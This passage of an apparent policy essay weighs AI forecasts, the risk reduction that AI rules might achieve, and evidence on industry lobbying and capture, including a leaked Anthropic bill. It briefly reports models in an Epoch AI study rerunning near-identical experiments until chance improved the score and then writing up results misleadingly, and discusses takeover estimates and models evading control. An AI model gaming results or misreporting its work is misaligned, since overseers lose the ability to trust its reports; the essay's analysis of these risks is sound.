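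Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast felt much too low. She added that the plausible range for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though it comes from harder tasks.

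A second piece of evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make the other trends steeper. METR studied this inside Anthropic, a leading developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main findings that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. The investigators saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

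The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of that assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their methods put the arrival of the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods extrapolate from the same few months of unusually fast progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

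Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as they now believe it is. In their older scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been slower, at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The November update is serious evidence that transformative AI could come soon, but forecasts that changed this much in three months could change back.

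Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but they had reached 94% by September.

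The superforecasters, who give the lowest estimates of doom, therefore have the worst recent record on AI progress. That record isn't enough reason to discard their risk estimates, because the sceptics in the 2023 project expected powerful AI and still thought extinction very unlikely. Someone who underestimated an AI's mathematics score may still be right about how hard it would be to kill eight billion people. Todd's results are a good reason to raise p and a much weaker reason to raise the baseline risk. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

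### The case for slower change

Models have improved enormously, and the best sceptical case rests on what the tests leave out. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the acceleration in benchmark results is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Much important work can't be checked this way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

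Epoch AI tested directly whether AI can do AI research, as Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe:

1. The researchers chose a training method that people had recently published and that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen.
2. They gave each model 3,000 hours of time on AI chips, no internet access, and the job of inventing a training method that beat a strong existing one.
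3. They compared each result with the gain from the human method.

Sol achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and then wrote up the results misleadingly. Two newer models couldn't fully match the human paper, even though their training data probably included it.

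Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they also call recent progress exceptionally fast. They tested only whether AI could invent one method, which is a small sample of research. Their result is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's speed without having original ideas. It does count against the forecast that companies could do without human researchers in 2027. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI research could accelerate itself, thinks this forecast has become more plausible. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that once AI does the research, a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

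In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with AI companies' internal data on time horizons, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates that convert benchmark scores to METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports from its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only about 18 months. Naam's more important finding is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that lasts, the delay will keep getting longer, but four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will.

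Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize extinction probabilities, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because firms, laws and habits adapt slowly. They contrast this view with *AI 2027* in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and AI's small effect on GDP and jobs so far fits their view well. Slow adoption lowers p as the formula defines it, because AI must change society, not just pass tests, to count as transformative. But it protects less against loss of control, because a dangerous model could cause harm from inside the company that built it before other organizations adopt it.

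Policy should therefore treat transformative AI as a serious possibility within the life of any law passed now, without assuming that it will come. Setting p at 0.1 for a law meant to last fifteen years requires more confidence that the obstacles will hold than their record supports. A p of 0.9 is too high for a law that expires in two years, because it relies too heavily on one redacted report.

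### How much p matters

An example shows how this range affects the case for strict rules. As in the first section, suppose that a law has a 30% chance of working and a 20% chance of backfiring. Suppose also that success halves the baseline risk and backfiring raises it by a quarter. If transformative AI arrives, the law removes on average 0.3 × 1/2 − 0.2 × 1/4, or one tenth, of the baseline risk.

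The law also has costs. Let k, the part it imposes in any case, be 0.2 percentage points of risk. At Jones's exchange rate, this is about $330 billion a year in the United States for twenty years, so it allows for many useful products that the law holds back as well as compliance bills. Let d, the loss from delay if transformative AI is on its way, be 0.5 points. On Jones's figures, this is about nine months' wait for AI that would halve the death rate. The net gain in percentage points is

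p × (0.1 × baseline − 0.5) − 0.2

| p | Baseline of 2% | Baseline of 10% | Baseline of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.29 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
| 0.7 | −0.41 | +0.15 | +1.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | +0.25 | +1.60 |

The three baselines are close to the extinction risk inferred from the 2026 panel, the panel's risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the safety leaders' estimate of 25%. They are only reference points, because the surveys covered different events and the safety leaders' estimate already accounts for the chance that powerful AI is never developed. The calculation also keeps d the same in every column, although delay sacrifices less if AI would probably have ended in disaster.

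At a baseline risk of 10%, the law is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.4. At 25%, that threshold falls to 0.1. At 2%, the law is never worthwhile, and it gets worse as p rises, because there is so little danger to remove that a higher p mainly makes the law more likely to delay something good. The argument "AI is coming soon, so we must regulate it strictly" is therefore incomplete. In this example, it works only for people who put the baseline risk above 5%, and below that the same forecast counts against the law.

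Disagreement about the danger also affects the net gain more than disagreement about arrival does. With p at 0.5, moving from the lowest baseline to the highest changes the net gain by 1.15 points. With the baseline at 10%, moving p from 0.1 to 0.9 changes it by 0.4 points. Unfortunately, most of the new evidence from 2026 is about arrival.

The sign of the result depends on p only because of k, the loss people bear even if transformative AI never comes. A law triggered by capability imposes strict rules only after a model shows specified dangerous abilities, so it avoids most of that loss if no such model appears. If the trigger worked perfectly, the 0.2 points would also apply only when transformative AI was on its way. At a baseline of 10%, the net gain would be p × (1 − 0.5 − 0.2), or 0.3p, which is positive for any p above zero, so legislators who put p at 0.2 and at 0.9 could both vote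 for the law.

A real trigger would need permanent testing and sometimes give false alarms. If testing cost the United States $10 billion a year, or about 0.006 points, the law would break even at a p of 0.02. If the trigger also went off in one in five of the futures without transformative AI, break-even would rise to about 0.14, still well below the 0.4 for rules that apply from the start. The two legislators would still have to agree about the danger, because at a baseline of 2% the triggered law fails at any p.

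The trigger also has to go off in time. If time horizons keep doubling at the current rate and a regulator takes a year to confirm a dangerous ability and issue an order, newer models will by then be able to handle tasks about ten times as long.

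## Estimates of how much rules would lower the risk

Forecasters have made many estimates of how dangerous AI is. The formula also includes r, the fall in risk if the rules work, which very few people have tried to estimate. One estimate of r comes from a survey of biologists. The rest are the judgments of a few people who think an AI takeover is quite likely.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

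The most careful estimate concerns a much smaller disaster than extinction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 abilities that language models might gain. The median expert put the chance at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

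The study asked about safeguards in a separate scenario, in which AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk there at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% on the assumption that two sets of measures were in place, which the Forecasting Research Institute, the body behind the study, describes as follows:

- **Rules for AI companies.** Frontier models must be proprietary, so that outsiders can't download and modify them, and must have safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.
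- **Rules for DNA companies.** Major economies require firms that make genetic material to order to screen their customers and orders for suspicious requests.

The measures therefore remove 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds of the total risk and nearly nine tenths of what AI had added. (The 1.5% belongs to a different scenario, so the safeguards don't bring it down to 0.4%.)

This is a large effect, but the 0.4% figure assumes both sets of measures, and screening DNA orders isn't regulation of AI. A law that covered only AI companies would presumably achieve less. In one of the four stories about regulation going wrong, rules like the requirement to keep models proprietary entrench large companies.

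The experts assumed that the measures existed. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* calls for a law requiring screening, because American executive orders have only made federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen. It says screening is not on track to be good enough before high-risk models are widely available.

### How well such forecasters do

Most of these forecasters thought AI wouldn't match the virologists' test scores until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

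A later group of forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Their three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Active Site randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

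| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show that AI helped. The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best.

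After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The trial showed that in mid-2025 the dangerous scenario, in which half of non-experts can make influenza, was clearly a long way off, though the models are now much stronger. Nobody has run a comparable trial of the safeguards, so the estimated fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4% still rests entirely on the judgment of the sort of people who both overestimated and underestimated AI itself.

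### A limit of about 1% a month

No survey of this kind exists for AI takeover. The closest thing is an illustration in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. Under its preferred rule, the government would appoint independent assessors with the same access as a company's employees. They would estimate how much existential risk each company's work carried in the coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit.

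The illustration covers the stage that Gan modelled, 18 months at full speed from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. It gives a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at that pace, and around 40% with the limits in force and the United States still ahead of China. With three leading companies, it says, this comes to roughly 1% a month on average. The post doesn't show the calculation, but it is probably this:

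1. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months.
2. A 40% chance of takeover leaves a 60% chance of getting through all 54.
3. If every company-month is equally dangerous, the chance of getting through one of them is 0.6^(1/54), or about 99.06%.
4. So each company can run a risk of about 0.94% a month.

The same calculation for a 75% risk gives about 2.5% a month for each company at full speed.

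Using 18 months in both cases is a problem because the limits are supposed to slow the companies down. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so suppose the period stretches to 30 months. A risk of 0.94% a month would then add up to 57%. To keep the total at 40%, the average monthly risk would have to be about 0.57%.

The group offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also calls the limit of 1% a month enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure in each hour of flight, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. Gan's 8% is based on the same 75% and 40% figures.

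The 40% also assumes that the limits work, and the post explains how they might not. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A badly run version might displace simpler rules that are harder to game. The 35-point fall is therefore an estimate of r, but not of w or m.

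### What more cooperation might achieve

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of AI takeover at five levels of effort to prevent it. He put the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation (Plan A), 13% under Plan B, 20% under Plan C, 45% with only a small team inside a company and limited computing power (Plan D), and 75% with almost no effort (Plan E). Charbel Raphael weights these figures by the probability of each plan, from 5% for Plan A to 45% for Plan D, and gets an overall risk of 38%.

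Moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the estimated risk by 38 percentage points, but a law would account for only part of that reduction. In a world that reaches Plan A, companies and governments take the danger seriously, and companies would probably be more careful even if no law required it.

Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI developments in 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. This is a reason to listen to him about AI progress, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers or how much a treaty would do to prevent one.

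The AI Futures Project has since worked out its own Plan A, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Its supporters think countries could check on each other fairly cheaply. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and checking would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. If so, technical enforcement would be easier than getting the two governments to agree and keep agreeing.

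### Why the figures are so far apart

| Source | Danger | Without the rules | With the rules | Fall in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Epidemic that kills over 100,000, in one year | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.85 | 68% |
| AI Futures Project | AI takeover | 75% | 40% | 35 | 47% |
| Greenblatt, Plan D to Plan A | AI takeover | 45% | 7% | 38 | 84% |

The AI Futures Project's estimated reduction in risk is about 41 times the biological study's in percentage points, but smaller as a share of the baseline risk. Most of the difference in r comes from the baseline, and Kokotajlo's guess that a one-year pause would lower the risk by ten percentage points also depends on a high baseline.

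The share of risk that rules remove should depend on why someone's baseline is high or low. Applying the same share from the last column, say one half, to any baseline is a reasonable starting point, as in the previous section's worked example. But a person at 1% may expect companies to fix dangerous faults for commercial reasons, in which case a law would mostly require what they were going to do anyway. A person at 95% may think that nobody can make superintelligence safe with another year or two of research, so a law that gains a year would achieve little. Rules remove the largest share for people who think that safety work can succeed but that companies won't do enough of it unless required to.

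As in Ngo's disagreement with Kokotajlo, a high baseline risk also limits the harm a law can do. If the risk of takeover is already 75%, a law that backfires can add at most 25 points. If the law lowers the risk by 35 points when it works, it would have to backfire 1.4 times as often as it succeeded before it stopped reducing risk, even if every failure made takeover certain. People who accept the AI Futures Project's numbers can therefore be quite cynical about government and still want the limits, but the numbers are much less useful to anyone who doubts the 75%.

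### Whether policy news would change forecasters' minds

Another way to find out how much rules matter is to ask forecasters which future events would change their estimate of the danger. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. They put some of these, along with popular questions from forecasting websites, to eight sceptical superforecasters. Eleven experts worried about AI also answered some of the questions. The superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

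Each question got a score for how much the forecaster could expect to learn from its answer. A score of 100% would mean that the answer settled whether AI causes extinction. The score depends on both how far the event would move the forecast and how likely the event is, so a question about a shocking event that will almost certainly never happen gets a low score.

One of the questions was whether any American law would limit the computing power available to a person or company before 2050. Among the superforecasters it scored 0.13%, so it was close to useless as a guide to the risk. But it covered any limit set by federal, state or local government, however mild, which might include a town's cap on the size of its data centres. It also left out AI rules that don't limit computing power, so a national licence for frontier models might not count.

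Political failure seemed to matter far more. The experts' forecasts rose 4.2-fold on average if, by 2070, spending on AI was very high, making AI safe looked hard, and politicians paid the problem little attention. The superforecasters' forecasts rose 23-fold if AI unintentionally killed more than a million people by 2050 and the world's response did almost nothing to prevent a repeat. One person's answer greatly raised that question's score, and the group thought the event only 6% likely.

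Supporters of regulation could easily read too much into these multiples, because both questions combine a political failure with terrible news about AI. A superforecaster who learned that AI had killed a million people would become more worried whatever governments did next, so the 23-fold rise can't measure how much a better government response would lower the risk.

The answers were also unstable. Two months before the main survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, they had given one-minute answers to most of the questions. The two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.03) for the questions about 2030, though the correlation was very high for the later years. Many forecasters also at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers.

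### Why a forecast that assumes a law doesn't measure its effect

McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links between events to be causal, so their results can't be read directly as the effects of policies. For example, the superforecasters thought extinction was slightly less likely if there was no safe AGI by 2070, probably because they reasoned that such a world would have no AGI of any kind. This doesn't mean that governments should stop people from making AGI safe.

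Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. It would be a similar mistake to infer that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four fifths. Progress might be slow because the technology had reached its limits, and then nobody would be holding back a dangerous system. If a law slowed progress instead, the knowledge of how to build one might still spread, and companies would have a strong incentive to evade the law.

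Strict laws pose a more specific difficulty because they tend to pass when people are already frightened. One expert in *Conditional Trees* imagined that a major AI disaster would lead the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* includes a scenario from a 2023 forecasting workshop in which alarming news coverage builds support for a pause, and the United States then pushes for a treaty against the largest training runs. A forecaster who hears only that a treaty exists will reasonably infer that something went badly wrong first.

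This can make a good law look harmful. Here is an invented example in which a law halves the risk wherever it passes:

| | AI seems safe | AI has frightened people |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 4% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 80% |

Passing the law in both situations, rather than in neither, would cut the average risk from 22% to 11%. But eight out of nine times that the law passes, it does so because people are frightened. A perfect forecaster would put the risk at 18% if told that the law had passed and at about 10.5% if told that it had failed, so the law would appear to add more than seven points. Limits on computing power may have scored low for a similar reason, if the superforecasters thought such a law would reduce the danger but also took its passage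 as a sign that the danger was greater.

A simple comparison of countries with and without strict laws can also overstate how much the laws lower risk. Strict laws may pass mainly in countries with capable governments and cautious companies, which would have been safer than others even without the laws. Some of Greenblatt's gap between Plan D and Plan A probably comes from such differences rather than from the rules.

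It would be better to describe the world up to the day of the vote and ask experts for the risk if the law narrowly passes and if it narrowly fails. Williams and colleagues came close to this in how they handled the danger from AI. They held constant what non-experts could do with AI and changed only the safeguards, so their experts had little reason to treat the safeguards as evidence that AI was more dangerous. An expert might still have assumed that governments willing to impose screening would be better prepared for an epidemic in other ways, which would make the safeguards look somewhat more effective than they are.

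## Interviews and lobbying records on capture in AI policy

Most estimates of what rules would achieve don't account for how AI companies might change the rules before they take effect. There is some direct evidence of how companies try to do this, from interviews with people who watch the lobbying, records of political spending, and a confidential bill that leaked in October 2026.

What companies push for matters as much as how hard they push. Weakening a law makes it ineffective, which lowers w in the formula, while turning a law against rivals may leave the protection in place and raise c instead. Neither alone makes AI more dangerous than it would be with no law.

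### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

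Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, and duties for the businesses using an AI model instead of for its developer. Three had seen companies push for rules on individual uses of AI, as Laufer and colleagues' model would predict. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices written into law, so that they would spend nothing more and their competitors would have to match them.

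Only three interviewees discussed using rules to affect competition, which is what most commentators mean by capture in AI. Two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had not yet commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

| Channel of influence | What it looks like in AI policy | Interviews that named it |
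|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
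| Media capture | Companies shape press coverage, which shapes policy | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies reward friendly politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can read | 1 |

Agenda-setting includes telling officials that regulation would give China the lead. It also includes shifting the argument to technical details, where the company has all the numbers. The former staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

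Two interviewees also independently gave the same example of the revolving door. Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Several people expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret. A company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of law, and few credible experts on AI policy are independent of industry. Metcalf also argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that the AI industry is prone to capture.

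Seventeen interviews can show that a channel of influence exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Fifteen interviewees treated agenda-setting as important, perhaps partly because it was on the list in front of them. Three raised competition. Even if the 17 had been a random sample of experts, that result would be compatible with about 4% to 43% of all experts raising it. They weren't a random sample, and a company lobbyist might have described some of the same meetings as useful advice.

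Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there was hardly anything to capture. The interviews are therefore mainly evidence of what informed people expected to go wrong, and they expected weak regulation far more than monopoly.

### Safety arguments and the evidence officials receive

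Critics also worry that concern about catastrophe itself helps the industry. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that even sincere efforts to regulate AI risk could lead to regulatory capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Yew and Judge's 2025 argument that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The AI Now Institute, on the left, similarly complains in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that the vast majority of safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry, and that companies such as Scale AI helped the British and American safety institutes set their standards.

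This fits what the interviewees said about agenda-setting. But a voluntary standard displaces a binding law only if legislators would otherwise have passed one, and that is hard to show. Fear of catastrophe also led to SB 1047, a bill whose requirements would have been binding.

Tran and colleagues studied public records of the written comments that American agencies generally have to invite before they make a rule. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, near-duplicates and files they couldn't read. They then used a language model to extract every source that each comment cited.

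Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Of the 117 citations businesses made to their own research, 75 were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. This counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

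Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably does not capture AI policy through public comments alone. This conclusion seems right but narrow. A company that can get a private meeting can make its case there without citing sources. Trade associations, which usually speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so the companies may leave the formal argument to them. A developer also gets the most power over a regulator from what it knows about its own unreleased models, for which there may be nothing to cite.

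### Money to weaken rules and money to obtain them

The lobbying figures are older than the election figures. Wei and colleagues cite Cheng and Tanglis, who found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry hired 85% of them. In Europe, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. These figures show who lobbied and who met with officials, but little else.

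Donations came up as an important channel of influence in only four interviews in early 2024. Since then, AI companies, their executives and their investors have given over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate, and a dark money group doesn't disclose its donors.

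AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two networks with different goals.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, and its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
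| New York's 12th District primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave money to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections.

If Leading the Future captured policy, it would get weak rules or none, whereas capture by Public First might give its donors rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's public proposal in June would bring accusations that it wanted such rules. David Sacks, an investor and critic of AI regulation, has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers.

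But spending money to obtain a rule isn't capture unless the rule harms the public. As in the race models, a company may have an honest reason to want limits that bind everyone. One practical check is whether the rule would still make sense if it put no burden on rivals. A safety test that applies only above a high capability threshold usually passes this check, but a filing fee that every small developer has to pay usually doesn't.

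The money had surprisingly little effect. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, lost his primary even though his supporters outspent his opponents almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on that one contest.

After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that, in races where money could make a difference, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent most of their money on losing candidates. Republicans did badly everywhere in November, so their defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Still, OpenAI's chief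 executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The advertisements also did not ask voters to choose an AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against MAGA, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Some of the money was also hard to trace. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

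The spending may have affected policy even where it failed to win elections. A state legislator considering an AI bill has now seen a group spend $8 million against someone who sponsored one. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this effect in 2024, after the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views. Many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If such a threat works, legislators don't introduce the bills they were considering, and spending records won't show that.

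### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Anthropic has asked for regulation more loudly than other leading developers, so its private drafting is a good test of what such a company wants. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describe how it would work:

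1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and examine companies and their models. The companies may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the department.
3. To block the model, the department has to petition a federal court and make its own case.
4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and it has to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

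The risk must also be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

Anthropic's draft is technically strict regulation because a court could stop a release, but the critics thought it strict in name only. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the court has to weigh the harm of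 blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it.

Calvin's objection seems the most serious. It is hard to prove that the most important dangers are imminent, because a model that hides its aims gives little warning. If the judge also hears only about the costs of delay, the department will tend to lose the cases where the evidence is incomplete and the stakes are highest.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

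#### The override of state laws

Both bills would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks it would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is today. The draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. If the draft's rules went out of date, only Congress could strengthen them.

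An ineffective federal law can do harm if it overrides state laws that would have reduced risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state laws would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, and that the federal law replacing them would lower it by one point if it works and by nothing if it fails. The federal law then needs more than a 40% chance of working to make people safer on average. Without the override, any chance of success would be a gain. So a failure that would otherwise have done nothing counts under m, and b is the protection that the state laws had provided.

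This is the best evidence in the lobbying record for people who fear that federal regulation could increase the danger. It isn't limited to Anthropic. Leading the Future campaigns for an override, and OpenAI's June proposal describes the override in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Companies have a fair argument for one national rulebook, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. That argument supports replacing state laws with something at least as protective.

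#### What the company answered

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft bill put the company's public proposals into legal form and that Congress should act on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like in law. Some of its newest ideas, on pacing, weren't ready to be written as policy. He called the wording of the override "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

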